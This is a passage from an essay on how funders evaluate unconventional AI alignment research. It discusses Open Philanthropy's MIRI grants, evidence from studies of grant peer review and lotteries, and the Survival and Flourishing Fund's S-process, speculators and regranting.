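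More discussion would have settled some points quickly. One reviewer asked why *Asymptotic Convergence* had not used the simplest standard algorithm, and Soares answered that the paper included an example built to make that algorithm fail. But he wrote his replies after Open Philanthropy had made its decision. A funder could easily send the applicant the reviews before deciding and allow two weeks for a reply.

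Dewey, who had worked with MIRI before, was still not convinced after 100 hours, about as much work as a university course. Soares was surprised by how far apart their views still were, and admitted that he had answered Dewey's questions poorly until late in the process. Lewis could hardly imagine a fairer hearing, and wrote that blaming Dewey's doubts on a lack of understanding made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". In its own response, MIRI (2016) acknowledged that its explanations might be weak, or that the importance of the results might be hard to see from the papers alone. Even on the reading most favorable to MIRI, a funder can count it against an agenda if its leader cannot explain its relevance to a sympathetic specialist in 100 hours, because other researchers will have to understand it too.

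### Why $500,000

Open Philanthropy rejected the $1.5 million a year mainly because of its doubts about the research, but it had several reasons to give something:

- It might have been wrong. Christiano had thought about these topics for longest of the four advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.
- MIRI could attract more technical people to AI safety, and it thought about the subject in an unusual way.
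- Its research might improve, since it had just begun a second agenda based on machine learning.
- It had been early to explain why an AI system's values might not match those of people, and had helped other useful projects get started.
- Its staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy thought they deserved some payment for it.

Most of these are reasons to support MIRI as an organisation, and would apply less to an unknown theorist with the same five papers. Beyond its reservations about the research, Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic style had put some mainstream researchers off AI safety, and it worried about MIRI's lack of hands-on experience with machine learning.

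After weighing these considerations, Open Philanthropy thought a case could be made for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose the sum that would "most accurately signal" its attitude. It expected to offer similar amounts to strong academic grantees in the field, though not to the very strongest. The grant covered roughly a quarter of MIRI's budget of about $2 million, which showed that Open Philanthropy saw substantial value in MIRI without endorsing it fully.

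A sum chosen as a signal can also affect what other donors give. Four days before the end of its autumn fundraiser, MIRI had raised about $384,000, which Soares estimated was perhaps 35–60% of what past years would suggest. He worried that donors were leaving MIRI's funding to Open Philanthropy, or thought that Open Philanthropy wanted them to give less. Lewis thought the critical review might have discouraged donors. The fundraiser ended about $160,000 short of its $750,000 target, but gifts in November and December made up the difference. A funder that publishes a frank review should expect a similar effect, and can reduce it by stating clearly whether it wants other donors to give more, less or the same.

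### One enthusiastic reviewer

Lewis bet Carl Shulman, another forum user, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable to MIRI's research. He lost, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate and about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who met three criteria:

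1. The researcher was interested in AI safety.
2. At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers rated them as outstanding.
3. The machine-learning community generally regarded them as outstanding.

Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who met these criteria to a similar extent and was as excited about MIRI's technical work. The balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now thought there was a much more robust case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different the research was from other work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement.

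This is hits-based giving in practice, although Open Philanthropy said it would not generally make such a grant because of one review alone. The second and third criteria also address the worry that enthusiasts may be too easily impressed. But they concern the reviewer's standing in machine learning, and the advisers mainly doubted whether the research was relevant to future AI systems. An outstanding researcher may also be a better judge of relevance, but not necessarily.

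The value of one enthusiastic review depends on how many people the funder asked. Suppose a strong reviewer would be excited by 30% of valuable agendas and 5% of worthless ones, and the funder starts with a 5% probability that an agenda is valuable. If the funder asks one reviewer and that reviewer is excited, the probability rises to 24%. If it asks ten equally qualified reviewers and only one is excited, the probability falls to about 2%, because the other nine reviewers' lack of excitement is evidence against the agenda.

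Open Philanthropy did not state on its grant page how many people it asked about logical induction. Most of the 2016 reviewers had not seen that result, so they should not all count among the nine. But a funder that keeps looking for an enthusiast will usually find one, so it should decide beforehand how many people to ask and publish the number. It should also have the enthusiast talk to the best-informed sceptic. If the enthusiast can point to something the sceptic missed, the funder can give the positive review more weight than a simple count would allow.

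### The case for an open call and a panel

A few months after the grant, Dunja, a philosopher of science, criticised it on the EA Forum in *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*. The grant was more than twice the size of a European Research Council starting grant (about €1.5 million) and over seven times MIRI's previous grant, but the explanation was far shorter and relied on one anonymous reviewer. When Dunja asked Open Philanthropy for its criteria, staff replied that they had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning and did not have permission to share it or the reviewer's name.

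Dunja proposed a more conventional procedure. Open Philanthropy would publish the questions it wanted answered and invite anyone to apply. A panel of experts would judge the proposals and the applicants' competence. The winner might get about €1.5 million for a team of five over five years, and would have to show results before receiving more. Open Philanthropy could also split the money between two groups, in case one failed.

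The replies in the forum thread were of mixed quality. Lewis, who by then had given MIRI the $1,000 from the bet, corrected part of the complaint about publications by pointing out that computer scientists value conference papers highly and that part of the logical induction work had appeared at a peer-reviewed conference in 2017. He had once roughly compared MIRI's publication rate with that of Norwegian computer scientists, who produced about half a paper to one paper per person each year, and found them about level. Dunja still thought a few papers over two or three years was poor for a group with so much money.

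A user called Benito defended the method itself. In his view, organisations use panels when they need decisions they can defend, while Open Philanthropy prefers to give individuals a lot of discretion. He also thought the field was too new to have a suitable class of experts. He expected an open call to lead existing teams to relabel what they were already doing, and thought long private conversations would help researchers understand what the funder wanted.

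Dunja replied that experts can judge whether an idea is worth pursuing before they can tell whether it is true. Alfred Wegener was far too confident about continental drift in 1912, but Dunja argued that geologists could still have seen that it deserved more work. Without such a standard, cranks could also say that their field was too new for anyone to judge them.

The 2016 review supports parts of both arguments. Open Philanthropy had in effect already used a panel, and its members could judge progress well enough to find gaps in a proof. They were much less certain about relevance in the published reviews, as Benito would expect. The panel was also mostly negative, so MIRI might well have received less money under Dunja's procedure. Whether that would have been better depends on the results of logical induction and MIRI's later research, which a later section discusses.

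Another commenter pointed out that Benito's defence did not answer the complaint about secrecy. A funder that takes risks can still explain why it took a particular one. Part of the explanation was already public, since the 2016 account covers most of the case for MIRI and the 2017 page mainly adds what had changed. But the new evidence was the review, which nobody outside could check. In 2016, three of the four advisers had let Open Philanthropy publish their reviews anonymously. A funder that expects to rely heavily on one person's opinion should ask that person, before the review begins, for permission to publish at least an anonymous summary of the reasons.

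### The grants of 2019 and 2020

Open Philanthropy published even less explanation of its next two grants for general support. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records $2,652,500 over two years, including some money added that November, on top of the three-year grant that was still running. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave another $7,703,750. Both times, its committee for effective altruism support set the amount by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy wrote on each grant page only that it saw the pros and cons much as it had before.

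| Year | General support | Published basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Twelve reviewers, about 100 hours of study and a day-long meeting |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | One new review of logical induction |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Combined judgements of a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Combined judgements of a committee |

MIRI received about $14.8 million, including a separate $150,000 for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work. The detailed 2016 review led directly to about 3% of the total, and the two grants that the committee set made up about 70%.

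In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it would probably reassess MIRI in more depth after two years, though a funder may reasonably need less investigation once it knows a grantee well. To renew its support then, it would probably need to see a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the research's relevance, impressive results from the machine-learning agenda, or some new kind of benefit. On its 2019 and 2020 pages, Open Philanthropy did not say which of these the committee had seen. The members may have come to believe in the research, or they may have valued MIRI's other contributions enough to support it anyway. A combined figure cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the committee could have asked each member to score relevance, progress and other benefits separately, and published the averages.

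## What studies of grant review show about unfamiliar ideas

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI covered one organisation and used a dozen reviewers, too few to show how reviewers generally treat unfamiliar ideas. Science agencies make thousands of grants, and some have let researchers assign reviewers or money at random. Most of the evidence comes from medicine.

### Close experts and novel proposals

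*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment inside a real competition for seed grants at an American medical school. Applicants submitted 150 short proposals for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. The 142 reviewers were successful medical researchers, but only about a third had published on the disease. Each rated the likely impact of 15 randomly chosen proposals on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or what other reviewers thought.

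A librarian tagged the proposals with standard medical keywords. The researchers measured how close a proposal was to a reviewer's work by comparing its keywords with those of the reviewer's papers. They measured novelty as the share of the proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

Reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own work. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did (the standard deviation of all scores was 2.6). Reviewers were assigned at random, so closeness itself must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more faults. Rivalry fits the data poorly because the effect grew steadily with closeness for nearly all reviewers and was no stronger for novel proposals that might threaten a reviewer's research.

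The most novel fifth of proposals also got lower scores, although scores rose with novelty up to that point. This evidence is weaker, because nobody can assign novelty at random. The estimate comes from 689 of the 2,130 scores and adjusts for topic, length and the applicant's publication record. The study did not follow the proposals' results, so the most novel ones may have been worse on average.

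A funder can partly correct for closeness by having the same people read every proposal, or by adjusting for how harsh each reviewer usually is. The penalty for novelty is harder to correct. Close and distant reviewers marked down novel proposals by similar amounts, so averaging scores from more reviewers would not remove it.

Journals seem to treat novelty better than funding competitions do. *Is novel research worth doing?*, an analysis of peer review at 49 journals, found that reviewers did not substantially disfavour novel papers and that editors, especially at *Cell*, preferred them. The same paper cites evidence that funding competitions tend to select against novelty. One possible reason is that journal reviewers judge finished work, while grant reviewers have to guess whether an idea will work.

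### Seeing other reviewers' scores

In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane and colleagues (2022) tested how reviewers react to each other's scores. In two biomedical competitions, 369 reviewers scored 97 proposals. The researchers then showed most of them a range of invented scores, presented as coming from other reviewers, and let them change their own.

Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by an average of 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. However, the two groups' original scores differed, because a reviewer who had given a very high score could only see lower ones. Reviewers who had given middling scores could see either higher or lower ones. They cut their scores by 0.63 after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones, a gap that could easily be chance. Adjusting for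 the original score widened the gap, with a cut of 0.66 and a rise of 0.50. Reviewers clearly move their scores towards each other's, and they probably move down more readily than up.

These changes could affect who won. In 160 cases, the invented scores happened to match what the other reviewers thought. Reviewers lowered their score in 40 of these cases and raised it in 14. Four in ten of the original winners would have lost their grants, but that rate is very rough because there were only 15 winners. The study also did not measure how risky the projects were, so the conservatism in its title is an inference.

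An easy precaution is for a fund to collect everyone's scores before anyone sees another's, and to keep those first scores after the discussion. Three managers scored the strange proposal described earlier 5, 1 and 1. If the manager who gave it a 5 drops to 3 after seeing the other scores, and the fund keeps only the revised scores, the file no longer shows that anyone thought the proposal exceptional.

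### Whether scores predict results

The largest test uses more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. The first analysis of these data compared grants from the same year and review committee, and adjusted for the applicants' publications, earlier grants and institutions. A score about 10 percentile points worse went with 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%. Reviewers seemed to add information beyond the applicant's CV, and to be particularly good at identifying research that became highly cited.

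Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, because the NIH now rarely funds anything below that. Within this range, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. Using scores to tell a grant with above-average citations from one with below-average citations would give the right answer about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even among grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

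The two analyses are compatible. In the reanalysis, a score 10 points better was associated with about 96 more citations on average, but predictions for individual grants were typically off by about 600 citations. A signal this weak can help an agency that makes thousands of grants, but a fund that supports seven outside agendas a year, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund did in 2025, would gain little from it.

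Neither analysis could show whether the NIH had rejected better projects, because both covered only funded grants. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) examines 52 published experiments conducted inside working review systems. He concludes that peer review is more reliable at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work, and that evaluations depend mainly on who the reviewers are and what they know. If he is right, a funder should put more effort into choosing reviewers than into refining its scoring scale.

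### How long novel work takes to be recognised

Citations are a poor early measure of novel work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied 661,643 papers published in 2001. They counted the pairs of journals each paper cited that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to pairs from distant areas. About 89% of papers had no new pair. They classed the top 1% of papers in each field by this weighted count as "highly novel".

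| Result after 15 years | Odds for highly novel papers, compared with papers with no new pair |
|---|---|
| Among the 1% most cited | 57% higher |
| Among the 10% least cited, as opposed to the middle 80% | 15% higher |
| Among the 1% most cited by other fields | 95% higher |
| Among the 1% most cited by their own field | No clear difference |

The effect in the first row is small in absolute terms. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of being among the most cited, a highly novel one has a chance of about 1.6%. Novelty therefore raises the chance of a hit, as hits-based giving assumes, but over 98% of highly novel papers would still miss.

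Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in the first years after publication, and became more likely only from the fourth year. A funder that counted citations at the end of a two-year grant would tend to underrate them. The NIH analyses may have the same problem, especially for grants made shortly before the data ended.

The sample leaves out novel projects that failed without producing a paper. The researchers also counted a new pair only if another paper used it within three years, so their definition of novelty already includes a little success, though they checked how much such choices affected the results. A deconfusion paper that cites three forum posts and a logic textbook might not count as novel at all.

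For a physicist's alignment agenda, the "other field" is alignment, so Wang and colleagues would expect recognition to come from there. Lukewarm reviews from physicists would then be weak evidence against the agenda's value to alignment, although physicists can still judge whether the physics is correct.

### Drawing lots

A funder could stop asking reviewers to rank good proposals if they cannot do so reliably. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the best 20% and the agency then choose among these at random or according to its own priorities. Several funders now use partial lotteries, in which experts remove weak proposals before the draw.

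The Health Research Council of New Zealand began awarding some grants by lottery in 2013. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used the lottery as a randomised trial in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Philip Clarke, one of the team, told HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, that the results were inconclusive on whether funding affected later output. The trial compared winners with losers, so even a clear result would have shown only the effect of funding, not whether lotteries choose better projects than panels do.

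The British Academy has used a partial lottery for its £10,000 research grants since 2022. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that, in interim results from the first four rounds, ethnic minority scholars submitted many more applications and received more awards. The Academy also wanted to reduce assessors' work. It extended the trial to another programme in autumn 2024, but has not yet shown whether the lottery leads to better or more original research.

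The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme offers the closest evidence to what an alignment funder would want. It funds risky projects with €50,000–175,000 for up to two years. An international jury decides which anonymous applications are good enough, and a draw helps to pick the winners. Anete Vingre's firm, Technopolis, evaluated the programme for the fund. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* reports that applicants' success depended less on their past citations than in the fund's ordinary programme, and more on signs of novelty and interdisciplinary work. Citations to the resulting work also varied more. About a quarter of the winners said their projects had not met their original aims, but most had no trouble publishing what they found.

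Vingre credits the lottery with changing what the fund supports. That may be partly right, but 1000 Ideas also differs from the ordinary programme in its anonymity, grant size and invitation to take risks. A draw can only stop the final ranking from counting against novel proposals, and a jury that dislikes unfamiliar work can still exclude it before the draw.

### Golden tickets and funding by disagreement

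A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund one proposal per round, whatever the others think. It would have funded the proposal with scores of 5, 1 and 1. The Villum Foundation in Denmark has used golden tickets in its Villum Experiment programme, which began making awards in 2017. According to CFA's *A study of the influence of blind peer review*, the programme's reviewers work independently and do not know who the applicants are.

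Little is known about how well the tickets work. In *Wildcard in the review panel*, Feliciani (2026) points out that few projects win only because of a ticket, so a funder would need many years to collect enough cases. He also notes that reviewers who choose before seeing other scores may waste the ticket on a proposal that would have won anyway, while those who choose afterwards may hold back when they learn that everybody else dislikes the proposal. A funder could avoid both problems by having reviewers name their choice in advance and using the ticket only if that proposal would otherwise be rejected. Feliciani suggests also asking for a written justification, since a ticket lets reviewers act on personal bias.

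Funders could also favour proposals that divide reviewers, which tend to be rejected when scores are averaged. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked biomedical scientists to choose between projects with different sets of review scores, and the scientists preferred those with more disagreement. This preference doesn't show that divisive projects turn out better.

Boudreau and colleagues found no more disagreement about novel proposals than about ordinary ones, so funding the proposals that reviewers disagreed about most would not have helped novelty in that competition. Small panels also give poor estimates of disagreement. With three reviewers and normally distributed scores, the true spread of opinion could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed spread. A funder would do better to read the reviewers' reasons, since a 5 and a 1 could mean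 that they disagree about whether a theorem matters or that only one of them found the mistake in its proof.

Changing who reviews can matter more than any of these rules. In 2024 the Volkswagen Foundation had both a panel and the applicants themselves assess the same 140 proposals. *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation* reports that the panel chose 11 and the applicants chose 10, with only three on both lists, so the applicants alone would have rejected eight of the panel's choices. The overlap was still probably more than chance, since two random lists would share at least three proposals only about 3% of the time.

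### What carries over to alignment

The advice to collect scores independently carries over most easily, because it takes almost no effort and depends little on the subject. The finding about close experts is less certain to carry over. All of Boudreau's reviewers were medical researchers, and according to the paper, the distances between them were more like those between subfields than between whole disciplines. An alignment researcher reading algebraic geometry is much further away, and might give a low score to a proposal they can't follow. Distant reviewers would then be harsher than close ones, the opposite of what Boudreau found.

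Small reviewer pools also make some remedies impractical. To adjust scores for a reviewer's harshness, a funder has to estimate that harshness from the reviewer's scores. Given the variation that Boudreau and colleagues found, the estimate's typical error is about 0.4 points with 15 scores but about 1 point with three, which is as large as the effect the funder is trying to remove.

A grant lottery depends on a good first filter. The NIH grants that Fang and colleagues studied came from professional scientists and had already been chosen over most competing applications, whereas an open alignment fund also receives crank work. In the earlier example, nearly all the proposals that passed a quick screen were still worthless, so the draw has to come after expert review.

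The biggest gap in these studies is that none tested whether reviewers can predict which projects will reduce risk. Citations are partly a measure of progress and partly a measure of popularity. Reviewers may be worse at predicting risk reduction than citations, because they get so little feedback on it. They may also be better, because some proposals have an obvious flaw in their theory of change. A funder that used a lottery would therefore still need someone to judge each proposal's relevance to reducing risk before the draw.

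Alignment funders could run their own trials, but one round would rarely include enough teams. The Alignment Project, for example, could have drawn lots among the shortlisted teams its panel found hardest to separate, then compared winners with losers a few years later. Even a draw among all 101 shortlisted teams would have been only slightly larger than the New Zealand trial, so several funders would probably have to pool their results.

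## Relying on other people's judgement

A small fund can rarely hire a dozen reviewers for one theorist. A manager who cannot follow the theory usually relies on an impression of the researcher or on the opinion of someone they trust. The LTFF's managers did both in a round of 21 grants in spring 2019 and published their reasons.

### Four grants in the April 2019 round

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), the manager who was most excited about a grant usually wrote the explanation. Alex Zhu wrote three of them, each for a $30,000 grant to an independent researcher doing deconfusion work:

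- *A study of safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift in biological complex systems* drew on complex systems science and theoretical biology. Most mutations kill neither the organism nor its ecosystem, although both are so intricate that one might expect any change to wreck them. The researcher hoped this would clarify how an AI system could try new things safely and keep working when its surroundings change.
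- *Formalizing perceptual complexity with application to safe intelligence amplification* aimed at proofs about what an AI system can represent. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can represent positions and sequences of moves, which are not rich enough to express a plan for taking over the world. The researcher wanted to turn that intuition into a theorem about a system's design and training.
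- *A research agenda rigorously connecting the internal and external views of value synthesis* looked for the basic elements of layered abstractions, using category theory, type theory, differential geometry and theoretical neuroscience.

Zhu gave almost the same reasons for each project. Zhu found the research directions promising, learned a lot about AI safety in every conversation with the researcher, and expected researchers at MIRI to assess the quality of the work. For the second project, Zhu disclosed having founded a software company with the applicant, who had managed six engineers there for two years. A MIRI researcher had also recommended the third project.

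Someone who teaches a well-informed listener something new in every conversation probably has original ideas, and this is harder to fake than a polished proposal. But a listener can learn a lot about ecosystems without any of it making AI safer, and people with mistaken theories can also be fascinating. Zhu gave no example of anything learned in these conversations. Even one would have let donors judge whether it concerned AI safety or only biology.

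MIRI's assessment would come after the fund had paid, so it could help with a renewal but not with the original decision. MIRI was a natural choice to judge progress in deconfusion research, but a weaker check on relevance because its researchers already believed in this type of work. MIRI also received $50,000 in the same round.

Oliver Habryka gave a very different explanation for a fourth $30,000 grant, to Alex Turner, then a doctoral student in computer science. Turner was working on impact measures, mathematical definitions of how much an agent changes its environment. With a good measure, a system told to make paperclips might make a few thousand and leave the rest of the world alone. Habryka thought this work was very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of alignment, and various other researchers had told him the same.

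Habryka recommended the grant mainly because of how Turner worked. Turner had reviewed many mathematics textbooks on LessWrong, started on open problems before finishing the usual reading, and published hypotheses early so that others could criticise them. This approach had quickly led to new contributions. Habryka also relied on researchers he trusted who did like impact measures. He wrote that without their support he would probably have recommended less money or none.

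Donors could check much of this, because the reviews and posts were public. Habryka also made it clear that Turner's habits suggested Turner would make progress, while he relied on other people's opinions to decide whether the problem was relevant. However, Habryka didn't name those people or say how many he had asked. That number matters, as it does for the one enthusiastic review of logical induction, because support from two people out of three would mean much more than support from two out of ten.

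He was willing to check less when less was at stake. In the same round he recommended $10,000 for someone to study AI safety before starting a doctorate, although he had not had time to look into the positive reviews he had heard. It was the smallest grant of the round, and he thought it unlikely to do much harm. (A later section looks at which signals went with productive work.)

### How the S-process combines opinions

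A donor with several trusted advisers has to decide what to do when they disagree. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Habryka developed the S-process for this purpose. The S stands for "simulation", according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, because software shows what the grants would be before anyone commits to them. A round works roughly like this:

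1. The recommenders mark which applicants they want to investigate and declare any conflicts of interest. The others vote on whether a conflicted recommender should stand aside.
2. Each recommender draws a marginal value curve for each applicant, which shows how much good they think each further dollar would do.
3. The software shows where the recommenders disagree most. They discuss those cases and revise their curves.
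4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much each further dollar is worth in that person's hands.
5. The software gives each recommender's money to the applicants that recommender values most, after allowing for what the other recommenders have already funded.
6. The funder looks at the result and makes any final changes.

Suppose a funder has $200,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally. The numbers below are the value they put on each dollar.

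| Applicant | Ana, first $50,000 | Ana, next $50,000 | Ben, first $50,000 | Ben, next $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological theory | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety benchmark | 8 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Training course | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

If the funder averaged the scores, the first $50,000 for the theory would score 5. Both halves of the benchmark (8.5 and 6) and of the course (7.5 and 5.5) would score higher, so those two projects would get all the money.

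Under the S-process, Ana and Ben take turns. Ana gives her first $50,000 to the theory and Ben gives his to the benchmark. Ana now values the benchmark's next dollar at only 5, so she funds the course. Ben then gives the benchmark its second $50,000. The theory gets $50,000 although Ben thinks it is worthless, and the course gets half of what it would have received. Real rounds work the same way, in much smaller steps. The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about.

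The theory still depends on the funder's trust in Ana. If the funder gave the whole $200,000 to Ben, it would get nothing.

This also makes the process vulnerable to the optimizer's curse. The 2025 round had twelve recommenders. If they judged equally good projects with independent errors, the highest of the twelve estimates for each project would be too high by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. Discussion can correct some of that error if the most enthusiastic recommender listens to the sceptics without simply giving in to them. Recommenders can also publicly disown a grant. The published list for 2025 marks two recipients this way, and neither is an outside agenda.

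The fund also tried averaging in 2025, through a simulated recommender that used the mean of everyone's curves. It accounted for about 10% of the money in the round and 13% of the money for the seven outside agendas listed earlier, so averaging did not hurt those agendas as a group. However, $147,000 of the $242,000 it gave them went to the Eisenstat Research Program. Timaeus received $1,000 from the simulated recommender, and Live Theory and PIBBSS received nothing. These figures are hard to interpret, since a low one may just mean that other recommenders had already met the need.

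The choice of recommenders seems to have mattered more. The three recommenders on the Freedom track accounted for 54% of the money for the seven agendas, compared with 41% of the money in the whole round. Recommenders change from round to round, so a theorist who does well one year may find no strong supporter the next.

### What the curves can and can't express

A respondent who knows the software from the inside explains in *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* that recommenders can't value any dollar more than the one before. This suits an organisation that spends its first money on its best idea, but it fits a lone theorist badly. Someone who needs $80,000 to leave a job for a year may have no use for $20,000. The best a recommender can do is spread the project's value evenly over the $80,000, but the simulation may then stop halfway and award half a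 salary, which the funder would have to notice and fix at the end.

An early version of the software had another disadvantage for small projects. By default, the value it assigned to each additional dollar fell in a straight line, reaching zero at the most an applicant could use. After $50,000, that value would be 95% of its starting level for an applicant who could use $1 million, but 50% for a theorist who could use only $100,000. Recommenders could change the shape of the curve to compensate, but applicants still had a reason to describe bigger plans.

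Habryka explained the design in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund. He said wealthy donors struggle to find anyone they would trust with most of their fortune. The S-process requires less trust because donors see the proposed grants and the reasoning before deciding whether to give $2 million or nothing. Deciding last also lets them check for gaming. For example, if Ana really valued the benchmark at 12, she could enter 8, leave Ben to pay for it, and keep her own money for the theory.

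Habryka also thinks that recommenders should specialise, and objects to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's wish for all of them to look at every application. The fund requires them only to skim each eligible one. If recommenders specialised, the person best able to read a mathematical agenda would have more time for it. But fewer recommenders would look at it, which would reduce the chance that one of them would be enthusiastic about it.

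### Speculators and what they gain by agreeing

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lets about 40 people called speculators approve grants before its main round, from budgets that are typically $400,000 each. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* explains how the fund adjusts these budgets afterwards. In its example, a speculator with $200,000 approves a $50,000 grant, leaving $150,000. The next round's recommenders judge that grant to be worth as much as $33,000 spent on the best use in the round. Tallinn has chosen to repay three times this value, so the speculator gets back $99,000 and has $249,000 to recommend. If the speculator is also a recommender, the software leaves out their own opinion.

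At that rate, a $50,000 grant pays for itself if the recommenders value it at about $16,700. That leaves room for some risk, but a long shot would still lose the speculator money on average. Suppose an outside agenda has a 20% chance of impressing the next recommenders, who would value it at $45,000, and an 80% chance of seeming worthless. The speculator would get back $27,000 on average and lose $23,000 of budget. Speculators may accept this loss, and the fund tells them that they can support things the round is unlikely to value. But to keep their influence, they have to predict what other people will think within months, regardless of whether the research eventually helps with alignment.

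Speculators and recommenders sometimes favor very different amounts. In 2025 the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received $235,000 from speculators and could keep it all, though recommenders later supported only $85,000. The Eisenstat Research Program received $20,000 from speculators, while recommenders supported $593,000. Speculators may have given it so little because they expected it to be funded in the main round, so the gap is not necessarily a disagreement about merit.

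### Ryan Kidd's $25,000 for PIBBSS

A donor can hand over the decision more completely by giving a budget to a regrantor. In 2024 Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS and is a regrantor on Manifund, gave $25,000 to PIBBSS. Kidd wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024) that he thought it mainly supported basic research with a low chance of paying off. He thought such research might become critical if early AI systems could not help solve alignment, if AI capabilities jumped suddenly, or if advanced AI took longer to arrive than he expected.

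Kidd preferred MATS's own mix of projects, about half basic and half applied, as an overall strategy. But MATS and the AI companies were already doing that work, so he thought PIBBSS filled a gap. He also hoped PIBBSS would develop people who can connect exploratory theory with experiments. He thought such people needed 12 to 24 months of training, but the main MATS programme lasted ten weeks.

This is a case for including such research in the portfolio, but it does not show that any particular project is good. Kidd said, "I don't really know how to evaluate such research myself". He preferred to defer to experts and thought PIBBSS was well placed to provide them, so in effect he relied on the recipient to judge the research he was funding.

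Donors can reasonably rely on a recipient's judgement if they have good grounds to trust the recipient. Kidd pointed to earlier work by people PIBBSS had supported, including Adam Shai's use of computational mechanics to study language models. He also knew and respected its operations director. But Nora Ammann, whose vision and understanding of the research he had admired, had stepped down from leadership that June, so much of his evidence concerned someone who no longer made the decisions. He did not know the new research director, Lucas Teixeira, very well, and he had not examined how PIBBSS chose its applicants, which the next section does.

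Kidd also worried that PIBBSS was moving towards mainstream interpretability, which would weaken his reason for funding it. Teixeira replied that new conceptual work was still the main focus, and that experiments would help researchers develop it. Ammann agreed that theory needed more contact with experiments, and said she had not been entirely happy with the research from the first two years. A regrantor who asked these questions before making a grant would have learned more about what it would fund.

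The sum was the minimum the project had asked for. Kidd chose it so that other donors would have time to consider PIBBSS and perhaps contribute. PIBBSS already had a large budget and a track record, so he thought his money would make less difference there than at a smaller, more speculative project. He was open to giving much more if its fundraising failed.

Regranting lets one person act without persuading a committee, but somebody still has to choose the regrantor. Plex criticised Manifund's choices, partly because one regrantor had started a company to automate the economy. Manifund's representative answered that this person had not yet made a grant, and that Manifund was less pessimistic about AI than plex. A donor who knows little about theory would struggle to settle that argument, because it is partly about which view of AI risk a good judge should hold.

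### When several endorsements count as one

Kidd mostly deferred to PIBBSS in making the grant, so a later donor who took the grant as another favourable opinion of PIBBSS's research would be counting PIBBSS's own opinion twice.

The error can be large. In an earlier example, one excited reviewer raised the chance that an agenda was valuable from 5% to 24%. What two more endorsements add depends on where they came from:

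| How the second and third endorsements arose | Chance that the agenda is valuable |
|---|---|
| Both people judged the work independently | 92% |
| Each had an even chance of just repeating the first opinion | 33% |
| Both just repeated the first opinion | 24% |

Even when each person thinks independently half the time (the middle row), three endorsements give the funder little more evidence than one, because the funder cannot tell which opinions are independent and which are repeated.

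People can also make the same mistake without copying one another. They may have learned alignment from the same essays, worked in the same office, or assumed the same things about how advanced AI will behave. At least five of the eighteen speculators whom SFF names have worked at MIRI. One of them, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, is the MIRI researcher who recommended the third deconfusion grant in 2019. Habryka has been an LTFF manager and an SFF speculator and recommender, and he now runs Lightcone Commons. An agent foundations researcher who impresses this group may receive grants from several funds, and a new donor may mistake those grants for independent decisions.

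The few people who understand an unusual agenda usually know each other, so funders can't simply require endorsements from people who have never met. It is easier to find out how each endorser formed their opinion, by asking what they have read, when and from whom they first heard of the work, and which part they checked themselves. "I read the second proof and found a gap that they later fixed" is much stronger evidence than "everyone I respect is excited about it". Funders can also ask which similar projects the endorser would turn down, because praise from someone who recommends everyone is uninformative.

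In the review of funders, plex proposed that SFF's recommenders also name researchers they trust, so that software could use those researchers' views to help allocate small grants to individuals. This would bring in more expertise without taking much of the recommenders' time. But the software would have to correct for shared sources, or a single opinion could count for more each time another trusted person repeated it.

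### Friends, business partners and rivals

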